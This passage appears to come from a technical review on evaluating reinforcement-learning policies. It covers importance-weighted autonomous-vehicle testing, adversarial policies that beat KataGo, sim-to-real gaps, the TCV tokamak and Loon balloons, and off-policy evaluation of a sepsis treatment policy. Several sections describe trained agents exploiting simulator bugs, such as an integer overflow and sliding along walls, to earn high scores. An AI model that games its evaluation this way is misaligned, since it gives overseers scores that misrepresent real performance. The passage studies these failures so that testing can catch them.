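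The team then put a real car on two closed tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, so the experiment tested the method rather than a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The team needed 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban track to reach the same margin of error. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track. This reduction, on the order of 100,000-fold, makes it practical to use a physical car, but the estimate is only as accurate as the model of natural traffic used to compute the weights.

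Researchers have since extended the idea. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can expose failures, and proposes mapping the risk around the vehicle to give a driving policy more frequent feedback about danger.

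### Beating superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides clear evidence that ordinary use can leave a serious weakness undiscovered. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, learned by reinforcement learning from games against itself and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat it. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its neural network to predict its moves, but had no access to the network's weights.

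Researchers trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The researchers blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

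KataGo remained vulnerable even when it looked further ahead. The adversary won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions, the adversary still won 72 percent. The 72 percent figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

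The adversary played Go so poorly that human amateurs could beat it, which helps explain why nobody had found the weakness. A program that trains against itself quickly finds and fixes easy exploits, but its opponent shares its blind spots, and nothing leads that opponent to steer the game toward them. People had practiced against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness, which requires a strategy that would fail against most other opponents. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

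KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. The original adversary stopped winning, but became effective again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For one defence, they alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary against it, for nine rounds.

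| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
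| May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped against attacks that KataGo had faced in training. After nine rounds, it could beat all the earlier adversaries, and attacks became harder when it looked further ahead. But a new adversary trained with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing power still beat it. Humans saw the variations in the ring attack as minor and could defend against all of them with similar ease.

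Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, and ring attacks still worked. They suspect that training a program only against itself causes the weakness, but they inferred this mainly by ruling out the network design. In these experiments, passing a test against known attacks was poor evidence of safety against new ones. A developer who reuses the same adversary after every update may be measuring only whether the agent has learned to beat that adversary.

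Go also shows why a low failure probability can mislead. Before the attack was public, KataGo could have passed a huge number of random trials against ordinary players, and testers could have used the zero-failure bound to support a very low failure rate. That rate would have stopped applying once opponents learned the attack and changed the deployment distribution. Importance weighting cannot fix this unless testers can predict how often people will attack.

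### When the search looks in the wrong place

The predictor of Uesato and colleagues depends on weak and strong versions of an agent failing in related ways, but it does not require an accurate estimate of how much safer the final version is. Suppose the chance of failure is the difficulty of a starting condition multiplied by a number that shrinks as the agent improves. The predictor can get that number badly wrong and still rank the starting conditions correctly, so the search will choose the same ones as it would with the right number. But if training removes the old weaknesses and creates a new one, the predictor may select situations that the agent now handles well.

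The Go experiments give mixed evidence on whether this assumption holds. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against successively stronger versions of KataGo, so practice against weaker versions helped it learn. But an attack that worked on an early version transferred poorly to later ones, and the best attack on the final version worked poorly on the early one. A tester can guard against a misleading predictor by running random tests alongside the directed ones. Uesato and colleagues suggest using the estimate from the random tests whenever those tests find at least several failures, an approach that at worst doubles the amount of testing. This offers little protection against new failures too rare for random testing to find.

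A search also covers only situations that the simulator can produce. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather, so their tests could not reveal that a car fails in fog, however long they trained the simulated traffic. Lee and colleagues gave their simulated aircraft perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so their search could not find a failure that required a faulty sensor reading or a pilot who ignored the system.

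A learner that searches for failures may also find ones that could not happen outside the simulator. Lee and colleagues found one near-collision in which the aircraft began in such an unusual position that the team could not tell whether real aircraft would ever reach it. Developers who redesign a system to prevent such a case may make it worse in situations that do occur, for instance by adding unnecessary alerts. Someone therefore has to check whether each failure is realistic before deciding what to change.

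## How closely do simulator results match the real world?

Because simulators differ from the real world, some simulated failures could never happen in reality, and a policy that passes every simulated test may still fail on real equipment. Engineers can narrow this simulation gap and measure parts of it, but most of their measurements concern average success. A simulator can predict average success accurately without predicting dangerous failures.

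### Where the gap comes from

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI systems that act in the physical world, divides the gap into four parts:

- Dynamics: the simulated physics is wrong, either because a quantity such as friction has the wrong value or because the simulator lacks a mechanism altogether.
- Observation: the simulated sensors report something different from the real ones. A real depth camera may return nothing from a shiny or transparent surface, and real readings may arrive late.
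- Distribution: the robot meets objects, tasks or starting positions that its training did not cover.
- Objective: an episode counts as a success in the simulator but would not in reality. A simulated part may reach the right depth in its socket and still not hold in a real fixture.

Engineers need to know which part of the simulator is inaccurate, because a better friction value won't fix a badly simulated camera. An error in any part can also grow during an episode, since each action affects what the robot sees next.

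How realistic a simulator must be depends on what it is used to test. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how the industry tests driving systems, reports that engineers from several companies described shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce. A simulator without them may be adequate for testing how a car plans its route through traffic but not how well it recognises its surroundings. One engineer said that the policy itself can also differ between the simulator and the car. Developers convert and compress a neural network to fit it into a car's computer, and the converted version may respond at a different speed or behave differently. They then have to repeat the simulated tests, because the earlier results came from the unconverted network.

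In an experiment with a small-scale car, *Mind the Gap!* (2021) found that some failures of the neural networks it tested appeared only in the real world. The real car also tended to follow its course less accurately than the simulated one. The paper suggests friction, delays in the mechanical parts and changing light as likely reasons.

Other effects are missing from a simulator because nobody thought of them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm designed a circuit on a real chip. Such algorithms keep the highest-scoring candidates, alter them at random and repeat. The finished circuit could tell two signals apart, but only at the temperature of the laboratory. It also worked less well when the researcher disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit,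 because it depended on a subtle electromagnetic effect between those parts and the main circuit. An engineer writing a simulator of that chip would probably have left the effect out.

### Traffic that replays and traffic that reacts

Other people are particularly hard to simulate. The simplest way to fill a simulated road is to replay recorded traffic, so that every other car follows its original path with its original timing. This is accurate as long as the agent does what the recorded driver did. If the recorded driver went straight through a junction but the agent brakes, the car behind keeps following its recording and hits the agent, although a real driver would probably have stopped.

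Replay can also make a bad policy look good. If a recorded car slowed down to let the original driver merge, it slows down at the same moment for the agent, even if the agent cuts in so abruptly that a real driver might not have left room.

Alternatively, a program can control each of the other cars, so that they brake or change lanes in response to the agent. This prevents the artificial collision from behind, but the results depend on how well the program imitates human drivers. If the simulated drivers always brake in time, a policy that cuts in front of them will look safe, and if they brake too late, even a careful policy will look dangerous. Testers therefore have to compare the simulated drivers with real ones, including how they respond to manoeuvres that are rare in the recordings.

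A tester can check for some of these errors by replaying recorded human drives in the simulator. In the junction tests by Gao and colleagues, between 0 and 12 percent of those drives failed, depending on the simulator. People had completed the same turns on real roads, so most of these failures probably came from the simulator or its scoring rules.

### False alarms and misses

A simulator can produce a failure that does not happen in the real world, called a false alarm, or miss one that does. Engineers can expose a false alarm by repeating the test on real equipment. A miss is more dangerous because they see no failure in the simulator to investigate.

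Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured both errors for one traffic situation. They built a digital copy of a California test track from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. In the simulator, a self-driving car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated partway. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. They then repeated representative safe and unsafe cases on the real track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

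Of the cases that were unsafe in the simulator, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. The other 37.5 percent were false alarms. Of the cases that were safe in the simulator, 93.3 percent were also safe on the track. The other 6.7 percent were misses, but none ended in a collision. These percentages are rough, since counts as small as 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15 would produce them. The pedestrian also walked at a fixed speed in a straight line and never reacted to the car. The car's software included learned components, but the experiment tested the simulator, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

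Testers can filter out false alarms without track tests by repeating each failing case in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three simulators and treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all of them. This removes failures caused by a fault in one simulator, but it may also discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator can produce, and it cannot find a failure that none of the three can produce.

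To find failures that the simulator missed, testers have to take some of the cases that the policy passed in simulation and try them in reality. *Mind the Gap!* recommends starting with the cases where the neural network was least certain of its output.

### Agents that exploit the simulator

Training can exploit a bug in the simulator just as it can exploit a flawed reward. The examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* come from evolutionary algorithms rather than reinforcement learning, but both methods reward high scores regardless of how the agent obtained them.

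Software for landing aircraft on a carrier provides a clear mismatch between simulator results and the real world. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums that slow the cable down. In 1997 a researcher evolved this software in a simulator, expecting the problem to be hard, and got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The solutions created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle. On a real carrier, the same software would have stopped the aircraft and its pilot with crushing force.

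In other cases the bug supplied free energy. A simulator computes motion in short steps, and a simple method becomes inaccurate when something moves very fast. Simulated swimming creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies rapidly, which let the errors build up and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. In a later simulator, creatures with fewer body cells moved in larger time steps. Some shrank to a few cells, which made the steps large enough for them to sink into the ground before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed them back up, and they used the repeated pushes to vibrate across the floor.

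A simulator bug can also make a system look worse than it is. After researchers modified the simulator for a robot arm, the arm took five times as long to learn to reach a target. The change had disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it learned to swing the whole robot round by moving its elbow slowly away and whipping it back. A tester who looked only at the training times might have blamed the learning algorithm instead of the simulator.

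Reinforcement learning produced a similar exploit in indoor robot navigation. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) examined policies for Habitat, a simulator used in a public competition. Habitat let simulated robots slide along walls they hit. Policies trained by reinforcement learning learned to use this to slip around obstacles and cut corners through space that no robot could cross. The real robot stops when it touches a wall, so the shortcut fails.

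Developers usually fix such bugs once they notice them. The carrier landing was suspicious because it was too good too soon, and the vibrating creatures looked absurd on video. An exploit that improves the score by a few percent and looks normal would be much harder to notice without testing the policy on real equipment.

### Fitting and randomising the physics

Engineers have two main ways to reduce the gap in dynamics and observation. They can fit the simulator to the real equipment by measuring, for example, how long a motor takes to respond and then using that delay in the simulation. They can also randomise the simulator by drawing new physical values for each training episode. The training algorithm then looks for the policy π that maximises

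E[G(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from P

Here ξ is a set of physical values, P is the distribution the engineers draw them from, and G(π, ξ) is the policy's average return in a simulator with those values. Without randomisation, ξ is fixed.

Fitting works well for quantities that engineers can measure and that stay fairly constant. Randomising helps with quantities that they cannot measure or that change from day to day, such as the friction of a floor. If the true value lies within the randomised range, the policy has been trained on values close to it. But one policy has to suit the whole range. If the range is much too wide, the policy may become so cautious that it performs worse at the true value than one trained for that value alone.

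Neither method adds a mechanism that the simulator lacks. For example, no friction value would have corrected the overflow in the carrier simulator.

### A fusion reactor's magnetic coils

A fusion experiment in Switzerland used both methods. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, in place. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to control the 19 magnetic coils of the TCV tokamak. The policy reads magnetic sensors and coil currents 10,000 times a second and sets the voltage of every coil. They trained it entirely in a simulator, usually over one to three days.

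The team fitted the sensor noise, delays and a constant error in the power supplies to data from the real machine. They randomised plasma properties that operators cannot measure directly, including electrical resistance and pressure, within ranges taken from past experiments. They also knew that the simulator was inaccurate in certain conditions. If the policy entered some of these conditions or exceeded an operating limit, training ended the episode with a large penalty, so the policy learned to avoid doing either.

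Before each experiment, the team checked the policy's performance in simulation with random exploration switched off. They also ran an automated benchmark to confirm that the finished software always responded within 50 microseconds. On the real machine, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed over to the policy at a set time. The policy received no further training on real equipment.

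In the first demonstration, the team wanted to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's shape within 2 centimetres. Typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. In a later experiment, operators heated the plasma with a particle beam. The simulator did not model how external heating spreads through the plasma, but training had randomised the plasma pressure across a range, and the policy still controlled the plasma's position and current accurately.

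In reality, unlike in the simulation, some quantities settled slightly off target and stayed there. The real power supplies could also get stuck at zero output if the current in a coil changed direction while the policy was requesting too little voltage. The team therefore penalised currents close to zero during training, and the policy learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero. Degrave and colleagues suggest that a policy with a memory might remove the constant errors, but they warn that it could also adapt too closely to the simulator's peculiarities.

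The team trained its policies to avoid disruptions, in which control of the plasma is lost, but cannot guarantee that none will occur. For a machine that could not tolerate one, they recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic shut-off. The experiments lasted at most a second or two, and the paper describes a few successful ones without estimating how often the policies would fail.

### Balloons in the stratosphere

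Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used balloons to provide internet access from the stratosphere. A balloon can only rise or sink, so it steers by finding a height where the wind blows in a useful direction. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon and a Google team that included Marc Bellemare trained a policy to do this. They published the technical details in *Nature* that year. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer, so this is the developer's own account.

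The balloon's control policy learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. The main uncertainty was the wind, because a real balloon measures it only at its current and recent positions, and forecasts for everywhere else are sometimes wrong. The team first compared the policy with StationSeeker, Loon's existing controller, on simulated flights, and the policy did much better. They also added a separate safety layer to keep the balloon within safe limits whatever the policy chose.

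In July 2019 the team flew one balloon with the new policy over Peru and another nearby with StationSeeker. The new policy kept its balloon closer to the target throughout, but one pair of balloons is weak evidence because one may have met better winds. The team then tested a later version of the policy on several balloons for 39 days over the Pacific, where StationSeeker was known to work extremely well. Over nearly 3,000 flight hours, the new policy kept its balloons within 50 kilometres of the target more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. StationSeeker tended to rush balloons towards the target and overshoot, while the new policy let them drift and made fewer corrections. Loon then adopted the new policy for normal operations.

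The test was large enough to compare the average performance of two controllers, but much too short to show that serious failures were rare. Even if none occurred in 3,000 hours, the zero-failure bound would only show that the rate was below about one per 1,000 hours, and Loon's balloons typically stayed up for hundreds of days (thousands of hours). For rarer failures, the company had to rely on the safety layer and the simulator.

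### Running the same policies in both settings

Successful flights show that a policy transferred, but not how well its simulator would predict the performance of the next one. To test a simulator, researchers run several policies in it and in reality, and compare the results. One common measure is the Pearson correlation. If sᵢ is the success rate of policy i in the simulator, tᵢ is its real success rate, and s̄ and t̄ are the averages, the correlation is

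r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when the simulated and real results have no linear relationship.

Kadian and colleagues compared simulated and real results for nine navigation models. They scanned a laboratory, loaded the scan into Habitat, and had a real and a simulated robot complete the same routes around the same obstacles. With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. On a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 possible pairs of models changed order between simulation and reality. The competition's winner might therefore not have performed best on a real robot. The mismatch arose mainly because the simulated robot could slide along walls.

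After the researchers changed a few settings, the correlation for success rose to 0.844, and only five pairs changed order. They chose the settings to maximise this kind of correlation, so the correlation may be lower for models and rooms they did not use.

*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports an even larger change. On four tasks for robot hands and arms, scores on an existing set of simulated benchmarks had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, so better simulated scores tended to go with worse real ones. When the researchers rebuilt the simulations to resemble the real experiments more closely, the correlation rose to 0.895. A good correlation for one set of tasks therefore gives little reason to trust a simulator that is set up differently.

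Researchers who want to choose the best policy care most about whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious its ranking errors are. Each policy's score is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, or 0 if there are none. The metric is the average of these scores. For example, suppose three policies have real success rates of 80, 60 and 50 percent, and the simulator predicts 50, 30 and 35 percent. The simulator reverses the last two, whose real rates differ by 10 percentage points, or 0.1. The mean maximum rank violation is therefore (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.07, where 0 is perfect. The correlation between the predicted and real rates is 0.84, even though every prediction is at least 15 percentage points too low.

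### Video models as simulators

In a conventional simulator, engineers must build every object and specify how it moves, which is difficult for cloth, liquids and people. Since 2025 several groups have tried learned video models instead. Such a model predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's next movements. The policy receives the predicted images and selects more movements, and the cycle repeats.

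The largest comparison is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025). The team used recordings of robots to adapt Veo 2, a model that generates video from text. They then tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the video model and in reality. People judged whether each eight-second simulated episode succeeded. The video model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

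The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar things to the scenes, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the video model correctly predicted that soft toys lying nearby would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation was 0.86 and the rank violation was 0.06. The videos helped explain the failures. For example, when the simulated robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

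Smaller studies agree about rankings but not about the direction of the error. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared four kinds of policy on four tasks, from 20 starting positions each. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated, but the simulated scores were slightly higher. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the video models tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, although the researchers ran each policy only five times per task on the real robot. Since one video model underestimates success and others overestimate it, testers cannot apply a standard correction and need some real trials for each simulator.

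Interactions with objects remain difficult to simulate accurately. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model reproduced the robot arm's movements closely but had trouble making objects respond realistically. In one of the Gemini team's videos, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

The policies in the Gemini and *Interactive World Simulator* comparisons learned by copying demonstrations, so they had no chance to learn to exploit the video model's mistakes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning inside such a model might learn to rely on objects that appear or vanish, much as the navigation policies learned to slide along walls. The correlations found in those comparisons may not hold for such a policy.

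### From average success to safety

A high correlation between simulated and real results helps developers choose between policies, but it is little evidence that the chosen policy is safe. To decide whether to release a policy, they need its actual failure rate. Suppose three policies succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time in the real world, and a simulator predicts 98, 97 and 96 percent. The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is correct, but the best policy fails 10 percent of the time instead of the predicted 2 percent.

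An average success rate also treats all failures alike, so dropping a block counts the same as pressing a gripper into someone's hand. The comparisons are too small to measure how often rare events happen. Eighty trials without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about 4 percent of the time.

The Gemini Robotics Team looked for dangerous behaviour separately. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, such as a request to pick up "the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle. They kept only scenes where working out what was safe required both the image and the instruction. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. When told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when the team set up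 these scenes with real props.

This shows that a video simulator can find real safety failures without endangering anyone. But the report gives examples rather than rates, so it does not show how many of the simulated dangers were false alarms or how many real dangers the simulator missed. To measure the missed dangers, testers would also have to recreate in the real world scenes that the robot handled safely in simulation, as Fremont and colleagues did on their test track. The Gemini team recommends combining large-scale simulation with a small amount of careful hardware testing, but props that are safe enough for such tests cannot fully represent the real hazards.

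## Can records of an older policy show how a new one would perform?

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would perform. It is useful when a policy is hard to simulate and dangerous to try out. For example, a hospital cannot test a new policy by letting it prescribe drugs to critically ill patients, and a simulator of such patients may be wrong in ways that nobody notices. But the hospital has records of what its doctors did and what happened next. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) recommends off-policy evaluation where running the new policy would be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal.

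### Weighting recorded episodes

Suppose a recorded episode has T steps. At step t, the old policy observed situation xₜ and took action aₜ. Let old(aₜ | xₜ) be the probability that the old policy takes this action in this situation, and new(aₜ | xₜ) the probability that the new policy does. The ratio for that step is

ρₜ = new(aₜ | xₜ) / old(aₜ | xₜ)

and the weight of the whole episode is the product of its ratios:

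w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

If episode i has weight wᵢ and return Gᵢ, the estimate of the new policy's average return from N episodes is

V = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × Gᵢ

This is importance weighting again, applied to the agent's actions. Testers don't need to know how a patient's body responds to a drug, because the probability of each response to a given action is the same under both policies and cancels in the ratio.

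The estimate is unbiased only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take in the same situation. This condition is called overlap. If doctors never withheld a drug from patients in shock, the records contain no outcomes for withholding it, and reweighting the records can't supply them.

Testers must also know how likely the old policy was to choose each action. Software can record these probabilities as it makes each choice, but doctors don't write down how likely they were to choose another dose. Researchers have to estimate this from how doctors treated similar patients, and *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) warns that the result may then be biased.

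Finally, the recorded situation must include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. If a doctor gave a larger dose because a patient looked very ill, but the record omits how ill the patient looked, the drug may appear to have caused a death that the illness caused.

### One matching episode in a million

Suppose there are two possible actions. The old policy chose between them at random, and the new policy always chooses the first. The old policy agrees with the new one throughout a 20-step episode with probability

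(1/2)^20 = 1 / 1,048,576

or about 1 in 1,050,000. A matching episode has a weight of 1,048,576. Every other episode has a weight of zero, because it contains an action that the new policy would never take.

Suppose the new policy would always succeed and earn a return of 1. A tester with 10,000 recorded episodes has about a 1 percent chance of finding any match. With no match the estimate is 0, and with one match it is 1,048,576 / 10,000, or about 105. The estimate is unbiased, but it will never be close to 1.

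Overlap alone does not make an estimate useful, since it holds at every step of this example. The policies must also be similar, or the episodes short. If the old policy had chosen the first action 95 percent of the time, about 36 percent of the episodes would match. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) reports that these methods can be accurate when a new system resembles the current one but become less reliable as the two diverge. Feng and colleagues kept their weights manageable by controlling how the test traffic behaved, but a tester working from old records cannot do this.

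### Getting more from each record

One remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This method, called weighted importance sampling, averages returns that actually occurred, so it can't produce an impossible estimate such as 105. In the example, a single match would give the correct answer. The method introduces some bias, which shrinks as the number of records grows.

Per-step weighting uses the fact that an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. It multiplies each reward rₜ only by the ratios up to that step:

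V = (1/N) × Σ (over episodes) Σ (over steps) ρ₁ × … × ρₜ × rₜ

In the example, one episode in 32 matches for the first five steps, so it can help estimate the fifth reward even if it differs later. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) explains that using partial episodes in this way often makes the estimate vary less, especially when episodes are long. Per-step weighting still assumes overlap, known probabilities and complete records. It does not help when the only reward comes at the end, as with a patient's survival.

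The doubly robust estimator adds a model trained on the records. Let m(x, a) be the model's prediction of the remaining return if the agent takes action a in situation x and then follows the new policy. Let m(x) be the average of these predictions over the actions that the new policy might take. Starting at the last step and working backwards, with D equal to zero after the end, testers compute

Dₜ = m(xₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − m(xₜ, aₜ))

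They then average D₁ over all the episodes. The part in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted, and it corrects the prediction.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only the action probabilities or the model to be right. If the probabilities are right, the corrections cancel the model's errors on average, and if the model is right, the corrections average to zero even when the probabilities are wrong. In the two-action example, ρₜ is zero at the first mismatch, so from that step on the estimate is the model's prediction. Where the old policy never tried an action, the records cannot correct the model. An unrecorded cause, such as how ill the patient looked, can make both the probabilities and the model wrong.

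### The sepsis policy

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ dysfunction. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy that recommends doses of both every four hours. They trained it entirely on records and did not use it to treat patients.

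The team began with 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states and divided the dose of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Using most of these records, they counted how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could not recommend treatments that doctors had rarely tried.

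They repeated the process with 500 different groupings and used weighted importance sampling on the remaining patients to choose the most promising policy. They then evaluated that policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality.

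Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the policy's treatments were on average reliably better than those of human clinicians, but called for clinical trials. Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London's announcement, reported that the system matched or beat doctors' decisions 98 percent of the time. Researchers cannot confirm such a figure directly from records, because no patient receives both treatments.

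### Twenty-five usable patients

Earlier the same year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explained why such estimates can mislead in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who worked on the sepsis policy, co-wrote the paper. The team trained a similar policy on records from the same Boston database and set aside 3,855 patients to evaluate it.

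On average, only 25 of those patients had received the recommended treatment at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general, so the estimate relied on a small and unusual group. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

With a weighted per-step estimator, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to do better than the learned policy, the doctors and random treatment. The estimator kept only patients who had received neither treatment, and these patients were less ill to begin with. A doubly robust estimator put the learned policy ahead, but it relied on a model whose predictions were far too high, about 70 on a scale where 50 would already mean that nobody died. When the team used an estimator without the model, the learned policy's apparent advantage disappeared.

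Gottesman and colleagues also examined the comparison between doses and deaths. Mortality was lowest when the doctor's dose matched the learned policy's recommendation and rose as the difference between them grew. But the team found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that gave no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so the patients whose doses differed greatly from the recommendation were mainly those who were already very ill.

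When Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the published policy, they assumed that it would take its recommended action 99 percent of the time and some other action 1 percent of the time, so that no patient's weight would be exactly zero. If that 1 percent is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, one disagreement between doctor and policy makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement on an equally common action would. Patients whose doctors mostly agreed with the policy can therefore still dominate the estimate.

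### The reply and the later trials

In 2019 Jeter and colleagues criticised the published policy. In most of their own runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimator evaluates a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias could not explain their own result, because their policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had trained a different model on only 5,366 patients.

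The point about vasopressors shows that the policy had not simply learned to withhold drugs. It is weaker as a defence of the estimate, because the team calculated the policies by another method and used the estimator only to choose one of the 500 and evaluate it.

Komorowski and colleagues also noted that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time. This is evidence that doctors sometimes made the same choice as the policy at single steps, but it doesn't show that whole treatments matched. Even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time at each step, they would agree for 13 steps in a row with only about one patient in 8,000. The team acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

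Some of the same researchers have since pointed out that earlier decisions shape the recorded outcomes (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026, *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*). For example, doctors may treat a patient less aggressively because they expect the patient to die. The 2018 team had tried to exclude patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, but a record may not reveal every such decision. Training data can also count every death as a failure of treatment, although sepsis is sometimes the natural end of a long illness.

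The next step was to run the software in hospitals without letting it control treatment. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* set out an observational study in four British intensive-care units to check that the software worked reliably in real time. MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, describes a "shadow mode" in which the software's recommendations would be hidden from the doctors on duty, followed by a stage in which the doctors would see them.

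A follow-on study, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), planned to enrol 64 participants. According to MedPath, clinicians would say whether a suggested dose seemed appropriate and whether they would intervene if the system were about to give it automatically. The registry entry, last updated in February 2023, lists the study's status as unknown. Such studies can reveal software faults and doses that doctors consider dangerous, but showing whether the policy saves lives would require a trial that randomly assigns some patients to treatment guided by it.

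### When doctors change the advice

A system can perform well on average and still make poor recommendations for some patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used weighted importance sampling to evaluate another sepsis system on 6,928 patients. This system, which did not use reinforcement learning, compared each patient with similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death.

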